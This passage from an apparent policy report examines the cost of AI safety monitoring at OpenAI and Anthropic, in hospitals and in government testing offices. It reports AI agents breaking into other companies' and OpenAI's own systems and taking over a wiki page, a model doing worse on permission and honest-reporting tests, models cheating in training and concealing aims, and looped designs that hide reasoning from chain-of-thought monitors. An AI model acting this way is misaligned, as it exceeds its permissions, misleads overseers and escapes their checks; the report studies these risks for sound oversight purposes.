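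| 100% | $2bn | 16.7% | $100m | 1.0% |

Monitoring a twentieth of the computing at a 20% overhead costs as much as monitoring all of it at 1%. The bill therefore depends on how much of the computing is monitored as well as on the overhead, and the same "roughly 20%" could mean $100m or $2bn. Monitoring would be a smaller share of the company's total costs, which include wages and other expenses. If computing were two-thirds of total costs, the 4.8% of computing costs would be about 3.2% of the total.

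In reinforcement learning, a company uses some of the computing to run the model through attempts at a task and the rest to adjust the model afterwards. OpenAI's 20% applies to the computing used for the attempts. If the attempts took 70% of the computing in a training run, monitoring would add 14% to the cost of the run.

If monitoring costs $500m a year, as in the table, it would break even for society by removing a 10% yearly chance of a $5bn disaster. Damage on that scale now seems plausible from agents that can break into other companies' systems, but nobody can yet estimate the probability with any confidence.

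Commercial pressure is stronger when the company is monitoring paying customers. Suppose a customer pays $1 for work that costs 50 cents in computing. A 20% monitoring overhead adds 10 cents, which cuts the company's gross profit by a fifth, from 50 cents to 40. A 1% overhead adds half a cent. Managers would hardly notice half a cent but would have a good reason to cut a 10-cent overhead. The pressure would be greatest when chips were scarce, because chips used for monitoring can't be used to serve more customers.

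OpenAI told The Register in August that the 20% compute cost of its safety monitoring reflected internal research and that it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But when it released Astra, it extended the monitoring to all use by outside customers that involved tools. OpenAI describes the added compute cost as significant in Astra's safety documentation but gives no number. Because the August assurance concerned research, it doesn't settle who will pay for monitoring customers' use in the long run.

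### What the companies do not publish

The most important missing figure is the share of computing that is monitored, which OpenAI did not give in August, according to The Next Web. Without it, outsiders can't calculate the total cost of monitoring or tell whether it is rising. A company could also report a steady 20% overhead for years while moving work into categories it doesn't monitor.

OpenAI says its overhead varies a good deal between training and evaluation workloads, but it gives only one average. It does not say what fraction of sessions the probes pass on for investigation, or what an investigation costs. An outsider would need both figures to check whether a lower overhead came from better tools or from a higher threshold for investigation.

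The 20% also covers only computing. The companies don't publish what they spend on people who review alerts, but it may be modest. If a company runs a million sessions a day and one in 10,000 produces an alert that takes half an hour to review, reviewers would work 50 hours a day in total. At $200 an hour, that would cost about $3.7m a year. Keeping three teams on call day and night would cost more, but probably still far less than the computing.

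False alarms could cost more than the staff who deal with them. If a training run uses $2m of computing a day and a team stops it for six hours to investigate, up to $500,000 of computing may go unused, unless the company can quickly use the chips for other work. The half-hour rule makes some such pauses likely, because staff have to stop the work unless they can show that nothing is wrong. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI rebuilt the environments in which it trains and tests its models, which it says caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring overhead includes none of these costs, which give managers another reason to prefer a less sensitive alarm.

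### Paying for reasoning that a monitor can read

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that could read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, were much better at detecting misbehaviour in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

A company can get the same quality of answer from a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at greater length. OpenAI found that the smaller model could reach comparable capability and be easier to monitor, but that it used more inference compute in total. OpenAI calls this extra compute the "monitorability tax".

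Suppose a large model solves a problem with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a smaller model that costs half as much per token needs 2,500. The smaller model's reasoning costs as much as 1,250 tokens from the large one, so the tax is 25%. The customer also waits for more tokens, though a smaller model usually produces each one faster.

The tax is separate from the monitoring overhead and can make that overhead look smaller. If the large model's work costs $100 and monitoring costs $20, the overhead is 20%. If the smaller model's work costs $125 and monitoring still costs $20, the overhead falls to 16%, but the company spends $145 instead of $120. In practice, monitoring would probably cost more too, because the monitor would have more text to read.

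One objection to paying the tax is that written reasoning may not reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI's earlier research found that monitoring the reasoning does not stop all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind OpenAI's findings, answers that the reasoning only has to contain enough for a monitor to predict the behaviour that matters, such as whether the model will cause harm, even if the account is incomplete or unfaithful. Researchers have already used written reasoning to catch models that cheat during training by finding ways to score well without doing the task. This is a fair answer while the reasoning stays informative, but if the model learned to leave out the important parts, a company could pay for longer reasoning and get little for it. According to OpenAI, Astra is already harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

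The tax would also be easy to stop paying. A company could move its customers from a small model with long reasoning to a large model with short reasoning and present this as an improvement, since the answers would be equally good and cost less. Its monitoring budget would stay the same, but the monitors would have less reasoning to read.

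## Hospitals: monitoring AI where the user has to pay

A hospital that buys an AI tool has to check that the tool works on its own patients, and the money comes out of the same budget that pays its nurses, whereas an AI company can spread the cost of monitoring over millions of customers. In 2024, 79% of American hospitals with predictive AI said they monitored at least some of it after putting it into use, but only 58% said they monitored all or most of it.

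### What a hospital has to check

A predictive model gives each patient a score, such as the chance of dying within a year. Most hospitals get at least some of these models from the company that supplies their electronic health records. A supplier's model may have been trained on patients quite unlike the hospital's own, so somebody has to compare its predictions with what happens to local patients.

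*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit at Stanford of two models that pick out patients with whom doctors should discuss end-of-life care. Waiting to see who died would have taken too long, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year, and treated "no" as a sign of high risk. In general hospital medicine, the doctors identified 133 of 305 patients this way. A model from Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record software, flagged 34 patients. The doctors had also identified 26 of them, or 76%, but those 26 were only 20% of all the patients the doctors had identified. Stanford's own model found 69%, though Stanford had set it to give a warning at a 25% risk of death rather than 45%.

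The team then checked whether performance differed between patient groups. Among cancer inpatients, Epic's model flagged two of the 22 patients in one Hispanic group whom doctors considered at high risk, and none of the 13 men among them. The doctors' answers were a stand-in for deaths, so the doctors may have been wrong rather than the model, but a hospital would want to find out before relying on the scores.

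A model can also get worse without anyone changing it. During the pandemic, a similar model at the University of Pennsylvania became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths and failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to have the conversation, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* (2025). A routine check found the problem. Hospitals usually learn of safety problems from clinicians, patients or relatives, according to Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), but they are unlikely to notice a missing prompt.

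The outcomes needed to judge a clinical AI system can also arrive late. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed four such systems for 18 to 24 months. Outcomes came within hours or days in acute care, but took weeks for diagnoses and scans.

Monitoring AI takes staff. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes hospitals that assign a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist to each model. Someone also has to deal with the alerts, and *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* (2025) budgets a quarter of a nurse's time for one cancer model. That figure is an assumption, because no hospital had yet put the model into use.

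### How many hospitals do it

The best-known figures come from *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Among those users, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

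A federal brief, ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), adds the 2024 survey:

| Type of check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

The fair comparison for Nong's 61% is 71%, not 82%, because 61% is close to the 63% of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models in 2023. The increase is still a real improvement for one year, and evaluation for bias rose more.

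Hospitals may monitor their AI less than the 2024 survey suggests, because only about half responded and each described its own conduct. The survey asked what proportion of its models a hospital had evaluated, as Everson, Nong and Richwine explain in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025). A hospital that checked its models every week could therefore give the same answer as one that had checked them once. Another 18% did not know whether they monitored their models after launch, even though the respondent was supposed to be the person who knows most about the hospital's IT.

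Nong and her co-authors found that hospitals were more likely to evaluate their AI models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a hospital group or built their own models. ONC found a similar pattern in 2024, with less evaluation at small, rural and independent hospitals. Hospitals were also less likely to evaluate billing models than clinical ones, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, although a billing model can create barriers to care.

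The amount of AI that hospitals have to monitor is growing fast. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Most used it to listen to appointments and draft the doctor's notes. Hospitals with any AI used it for an average of nine of the 16 purposes in the survey. Richwine and her co-authors give no evaluation rates for 2025, so it is unclear whether monitoring has kept up.

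### A job that belongs to nobody

Money is only part of the explanation. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, but none described a well-funded monitoring programme. Researchers thought monitoring was the hospital's job, IT departments were busy keeping old software running, and doctors had neither the time nor the training. One expert compared relying on the doctor to catch every error to sending "everybody off the field except the goalie".

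Owens and her colleagues also argue that hospitals can benefit from not knowing about failures, because they are less likely to be liable for those they never discovered. In the incentive model, this lowers the loss *L* that the hospital expects to bear but does not reduce the harm to patients. One interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice.

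### What the checks cost

Stanford spent 344 hours over eight to ten months auditing its two models. KFF Health News reports 115 hours, but that was the average for each of the three settings in which Lu and colleagues tested the models. Data analysis took the most time. The doctors needed about seven hours per setting to answer the questions, and organising chocolates to persuade them to answer took 24 hours. Lu and colleagues think a repeat could take 75 hours per setting.

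Canvas Medical, which sells a tool that turns recorded appointments into medical notes, has published fuller accounts. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) report that evaluating seven versions of the tool took $25,334 of computing and 919 hours of clinicians' time. At their estimate of about $100 an hour, the clinicians' time cost roughly $92,000, more than three times the cost of the computing. Most of the clinicians' work went into writing scoring criteria that the company can reuse, and testing each further version costs about $3,600.

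At the same $100 an hour, Stanford's audits cost about $34,000, and a 75-hour repeat would cost $7,500. These figures cover one-off evaluations, but a hospital also has to investigate and fix the problems it finds. At UW Health in Wisconsin, a template change cut the accuracy of diagnosis coding in AI-assisted notes from 79% to 35%. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that monitoring caught the drop, but staff then had to redesign the template and retrain its users. The review found no estimate of monitoring costs from one hospital that another could safely use.

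The savings from AI don't automatically pay for monitoring it. Wang and Wang describe a tool that saved nurses in three Taiwanese hospitals between 474 and 981 hours a month. Unless the hospitals spend less on overtime or treat more patients as a result, the saved hours don't free up money to pay a data scientist.

Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked KFF Health News whether AI would be viable "if it increases the cost of care by 20%". His figure was hypothetical and is unrelated to OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead.

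Percentages from consultancies and software sellers deserve even more suspicion. A fixed share of an AI budget means little without the coverage rate and a definition of the budget, and the firm that proposes the share often sells the monitoring. Ferrum Health's online calculator, *Explore your AI Deployment Cost*, illustrates the problem in dollars. It compares $202,000 to deploy one model directly with $44,250 through Ferrum's own product. The larger figure comes from a Stanford estimate of the cost of integrating a model into a hospital's work, which is mostly a different job from monitoring it. Ferrum counts $157,000 per model, almost exactly the difference between the two figures, as value created every year, even though a hospital integrates a model only once.

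### The European estimates

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI, which includes many medical tools. When the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, it published estimates for an average high-risk system costing €170,000:

| Cost | Who pays | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | Supplier | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Verifying that the system meets them | Supplier | €3,000 to €7,500 |
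| Human oversight | User | €5,000 to €8,000 a year |

At €100 an hour, the user's share would pay for 50 to 80 hours a year, about the time it takes to repeat the Stanford audit once in one setting. Repeating the audit would leave little for daily supervision of the system, which the estimate was meant to cover.

Other estimates are much higher because they include the supplier's quality management system, its procedures for controlling its own work. A study for the Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, put the cost of setting one up at €193,000 to €330,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, added a year's upkeep and arrived at about €400,000 for a small business. Estimates with and without this system can both be right, because a start-up may have to build one from nothing, while a maker of medical devices normally has one already.

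These estimates all date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and rest on assumptions about how long each task would take. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The delay would give suppliers and hospitals longer before they have to pay, but the estimates would be more than six years old before anyone could compare them with actual costs.

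### Who else could pay

The vendor is the obvious candidate, because it can do some of the work once for all its customers. If 100 hospitals used Canvas Medical's tool, its whole evaluation would cost less than $1,200 per hospital. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after a sale. Few vendors seem to plan for it now. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had such a plan.

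A vendor has an incentive to judge its own product favorably, and it may not know that a hospital has changed a template or bought a new scanner. Epic has tried to divide the work by offering software that hospitals can use to test models themselves, as UC San Diego's *Epic plans to launch AI validation software* describes. Hospitals then don't have to build their own tools, but they still have to provide the staff.

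Insurers and public programmes such as Medicare could add the cost of monitoring to what they pay for care. A flat grant for each hospital would match the cost better than a payment per patient, because an audit costs about the same in a small hospital as in a large one. A $7,500 audit comes to 75 cents a patient if the model scores 10,000 patients a year, and $15 a patient if it scores 500. A payment of $2 a patient would give the large hospital $20,000, far more than the audit costs, and the small one $1,000, which would not cover it.

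Public payers could also make monitoring a condition of operating. One expert interviewed by Owens and colleagues pointed to hospital laboratories, which the federal agency that runs Medicare already regulates. A laboratory must validate even an FDA-approved test locally, name a director responsible for it and accept inspections. Similar rules for AI would establish who is responsible for monitoring, but not how to fund it.

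The third possibility is for hospitals to share the work. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that hospitals monitor abilities that many tools have in common, such as summarising, instead of checking every task separately. They could compare results without sharing patient data or models, but would have to keep records in the same format.

### Whether strict rules would hurt poorer hospitals

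Suppose a small hospital has an AI tool that does $50,000 of good a year but causes $10,000 of harm through its errors. Monitoring would cost $60,000 a year and prevent $8,000 of that harm. If the law required monitoring, the hospital would sensibly drop the tool, and its patients would lose $40,000 of net benefit a year. Hospitals with more money and more patients would keep their tools, so the rule would widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals.

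That gap already exists without such a rule. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in larger groups. Paige Nong told Tradeoffs (2025) that poorer hospitals need help acquiring and evaluating these tools. The objection also assumes that the hospital knows its tool does more good than harm. Stanford had to check Epic's model to learn that it missed four-fifths of the patients Stanford's doctors had identified.

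If ten hospitals instead split the $60,000, each pays $6,000 to prevent $8,000 of harm, and the tool is worth both keeping and monitoring. Small hospitals may have to share monitoring anyway, because they don't have enough patients to test a model alone. Lu and colleagues calculated that they needed 176 patients in primary care to judge whether a model's predicted risks were about right, and a small hospital would need just as many. Even at Stanford, many of the ethnic and age groups contained fewer than ten relevant patients, too few to show whether the model performed worse for them. A rural hospital with 25 beds could wait years for enough cases, by which time the vendor would probably have replaced the model.

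## OpenAI and Anthropic: safety budgets under commercial pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic have far more money than any hospital, but their safety researchers still compete for computing power with the people who build and sell the models. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem of controlling very advanced AI, but people who knew the work of the team responsible say the team never got close to that amount. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and shelved a planned release over safety concerns. Anthropic, meanwhile, filed to sell shares to the public under rules that give those shareholders very little power.

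### The promise of 20%

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team and said that, over four years, it would devote to this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the team. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team had four years to work out how to do this for systems much smarter than people, partly by using AI to help evaluate other AI.

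Ten months later Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, and senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests for more between budget meetings. The team still published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but it couldn't pursue its more ambitious ideas.

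These sources were anonymous, but Leike said much the same under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and argued for testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones. That is a reasonable approach to safety research, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%.

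Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence as Altman returned. One said the problem had existed from the start. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments about computing, so the team's budget depended on one executive's position in the company.

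### Why nobody could enforce it

Even a sympathetic accountant would have struggled to say whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and listed several possible readings. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, and that the total available to it then doubled every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth:

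| Reading of the promise | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Share of all computing in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 17 | 2.1% |

OpenAI could have dissolved the team after ten months without missing a deadline if it meant to provide most of the computing in the fourth year. The promise also covered only computing secured by July 2023, so even on the most generous reading, the promised amount would soon have become a small share of the total as OpenAI added more. And OpenAI had promised the computing to alignment, which it expected many teams to work on, so it could have counted other teams' work.

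OpenAI published no schedule and no accounts of how it used its computing power. In Chicago, a watchdog group could calculate the police oversight office's shortfall because both budgets were public and the law set the 1% floor. OpenAI made its promise in a blog post, which gave outsiders no right to the promised computing power. The team's leaders could complain internally or resign, and Leike did both.

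### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also got into four other services, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI found that agents had compromised its own research systems too. On July 20 OpenAI shut down the service that runs code for models in training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

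On August 7, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI then restricted Astra to its most secure research environments, and many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers could move them there. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, whereas in 2023 and 2024 its managers had repeatedly refused the safety team's requests for chips.

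OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the August restriction, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. They cover only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, and the shutdown on July 20 had already caused a sharper fall. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* fairly concludes that the computing "moved rather than stopped". The main burden of the restriction was probably engineering work and delay.

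After the short delay, OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Later that month, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

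### Why the restrictions held

In 2023 the safety team had a budget promise but still had to ask for chips, and it went without them if managers did nothing. In August 2026 researchers had to meet the security rules before using Astra, which stayed off until they did. The rules worked like a condition of operating, although OpenAI imposed them on itself.

The July incident also gave OpenAI a selfish reason to act, because the agents had got into its own systems as well as other companies'. The harm had already happened, so nobody needed to estimate its probability, whereas the Superalignment team was working on a danger that might be years away.

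Published thresholds probably helped too. OpenAI had defined a critical level of hacking ability before it knew that GPT-6.1 Astra might reach it, which made the evidence harder to dismiss. Astra's test results were specific enough to compare with that level, but nobody could have compared the 20% promise with a result in this way.

The evidence that regulators made a difference is weaker. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May explaining how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Ignoring its own rules may therefore carry more legal risk than breaking a promise did in 2023. But OpenAI attributed the summer's restrictions to the incident and to Astra's abilities, not to a government order.

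The restrictions were also much easier to keep than the promise. A two-week pause ends before the next quarterly budget, and OpenAI could use most of the chips freed from Astra for other work. Giving a fifth of its computing to safety for four years would have taken that computing away from other work for good. So the events of 2026 show that OpenAI will accept a short, expensive interruption after a serious incident, but they are weak evidence that it would protect a permanent safety budget in a year without one.

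OpenAI also still judges whether its own models pass, and most of what outsiders know about the slowdown comes from the company. This is a limitation because OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which a group of its agents took over a page on a German wiki, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, does not think companies should keep this power for themselves. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he argues that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until governments or outside auditors can enforce shared standards. Kahn finds this argument partly circular, because Pachocki also thinks the best reason to build smarter models quickly is to defend against other dangerous AI. Pachocki's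 two positions are compatible if a company slows down only when it can't monitor a model, but rivals would still have to agree on when that is.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't yet agree on slowing AI development. In August Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who follows AI safety, concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A company that pauses alone bears the full cost and may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI has since said it will press for international standards on when development should slow or stop, even if those standards hold back its own models.

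### Cheaper reasoning that nobody can read

Many business customers have been complaining about the cost of the most advanced models, which gives AI companies a reason to use less computing for each answer. One technique for doing so, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, may also make models harder to monitor. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that part of Astra uses this technique.

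An ordinary language model runs through its layers once for each token. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down its intermediate reasoning and read it back, and a monitor can read it too. In a looped model, one block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes anything, and these extra steps exist only as numbers that people can't read. Studies of the technique in general, not of Astra, have found that looped models can match ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing.

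As a simplified example, suppose a problem takes 1,000 sequential steps and each layer can do one step. A model with 100 layers needs at least ten tokens. If 20 of those layers repeat ten times, the model can do 280 steps per token and needs only four tokens, so the monitor sees less than half as much of the work.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring the chain of thought works: this need to write things down, and the difficulty models have hiding information in their reasoning even when told to. It lists a shift towards unwritten reasoning among the main threats to the method. Pachocki and other researchers from several AI companies and institutes had already called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025).

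Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless" and noted that reading the models' reasoning had been one of the only ways to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Several other experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and take it much further.

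Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He and his colleagues said they had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. He still expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design, and gave three in his essay a few days later. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

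Pachocki's answer is plausible for Astra, but outsiders can't check it until OpenAI publishes more about the design. It also doesn't address the worry about precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard. Pachocki also says Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, Astra may misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does.

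The saving from looping could pay for other kinds of monitoring. Suppose looping cuts the cost of some work from $100 to $50, and monitoring it costs $20 either way. Monitoring rises from 20% to 40% of the cost of the work, but the total falls from $120 to $70. The company could double its spending on monitoring, perhaps by training better activation probes, and still save $30. But no rule requires it to spend any of the saving this way, and customers who complain about prices would want all of it passed on to them. A manager who looks only at the percentage might conclude that monitoring had become too expensive.

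### What Anthropic's filing discloses

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the detailed account of its business that a company must publish to sell shares on an American stock exchange. The company is not short of cash. Mowshowitz puts its holdings at $131bn and its cash flow in the first half of the year at $3.9bn. It also recorded a loss of about $80bn, but he attributes this to an accounting rule that made Anthropic revalue some of its debt as the company became more valuable.

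The pressure comes from competition and investors' expectations. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8bn in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. The company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had fallen behind its rivals in the practical quality of its models. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800bn of computing, equal to almost 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

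Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in that quarter was 11%, about $1.8bn. If monitoring cost 5% of revenue, it would cost $840m a quarter, and halving it would raise operating profit by about 23%. Nobody has published the real proportion. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development spending, but not how much of it goes to safety. The cost of checking customers' conversations would normally be included in the cost of running the service. An investor could therefore read the accounts every quarter without noticing that Anthropic had cut safety research or monitoring, unless the company published the figures.

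*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with threats to the business. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could undermine its safety research, because its models do a growing share of that work. It also says that models have become better at concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. If that happens, a steady safety budget would buy less protection over time.

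Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, so insurance would not close the gap Shavell described.

Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Either way, long warnings are poor evidence of spending, because they cost almost nothing to write and companies include them partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

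### Who will control the budget

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors could cite this duty to defend heavy spending on monitoring if shareholders objected. But the duty doesn't specify an amount, and directors could also cite it to defend a smaller budget.

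Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, and public shareholders have the rest. If most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left for 90 days in the company that holds it, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

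Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders own about a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still a majority of the votes. That should reduce their personal gain from raising the share price at the expense of safety. Their majority also prevents an impatient fund manager from forcing a cut to the safety budget by voting, though investors can still sell their shares, and a falling price would matter to employees who are paid partly in stock.

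The structure protects the budget from outside shareholders much better than from the founders, much as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding was exposed to its own director. The trust could appoint directors who insist on proper monitoring. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he sees it as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. Four of its five seats are filled. The trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be good at questioning a budget, but they would first need to see one that lists monitoring separately.

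### Whether safety sells

A safety budget needs less protection from cost pressure if customers will pay for safety. Most AI companies fear that caution will let a rival overtake them, but Anthropic has always disagreed, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. The commercial argument is sensible, because a business that lets an AI agent into its files and payment systems has good reason to prefer one that won't leak or delete its data. OpenAI evidently thinks that buyers care about safety too, as Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, advertised Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model".

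Anthropic has also turned down business, refusing to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic won most of a court case over this in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and the company has asked for a rehearing. It warns investors that the dispute could put off other customers. Even so, its annual rate of sales grew from $10bn to $47bn in the year to June. Anthropic could therefore afford to refuse, though its growth doesn't show that refusing was profitable.

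SAN suggests that a high share price for Anthropic would show that the market prefers safety to speed. The price would be weak evidence of this, because investors would pay a great deal for any company growing as fast as Anthropic. They might also turn against caution as soon as it became expensive. SAN predicts that if OpenAI released a better chatbot, some analysts would call Anthropic slow and too safe.

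Sceptics can also point out that customers only pay for the safety they can see. A customer will notice if an agent deletes the wrong folder, but can't tell whether Anthropic investigates one in ten of its own agents' suspicious sessions or one in twenty. Until something went wrong, the company could halve that work without losing sales.

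## Government AI testing offices: oversight paid from public budgets

Customers can't see how carefully Anthropic monitors its agents, but governments can test the company's models themselves. The United States and Britain each have a public office that does this testing, and the European Commission's AI Office can also fine companies. These offices have no sales to protect, though they depend on politicians for funding. In 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to more than double the American office's budget and ordered the office to pause its public reports.

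### Three names and a small budget

The Biden administration created the American office in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

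The centre tests American and foreign models for abilities such as hacking or helping to make chemical and biological weapons. Congress has not formally authorised it, as FedScoop points out, so an administration could probably reorganise or close it without a new law. Companies give it their models voluntarily, and nobody has to act on what it finds.

| Fiscal year | Money for the centre | Full-time staff on all of NIST's AI work |
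|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10m | 67 |
| 2026 | Up to $10m, plus about $5m from a loan | 82 |
| 2027 (requested) | $27m | 111 |

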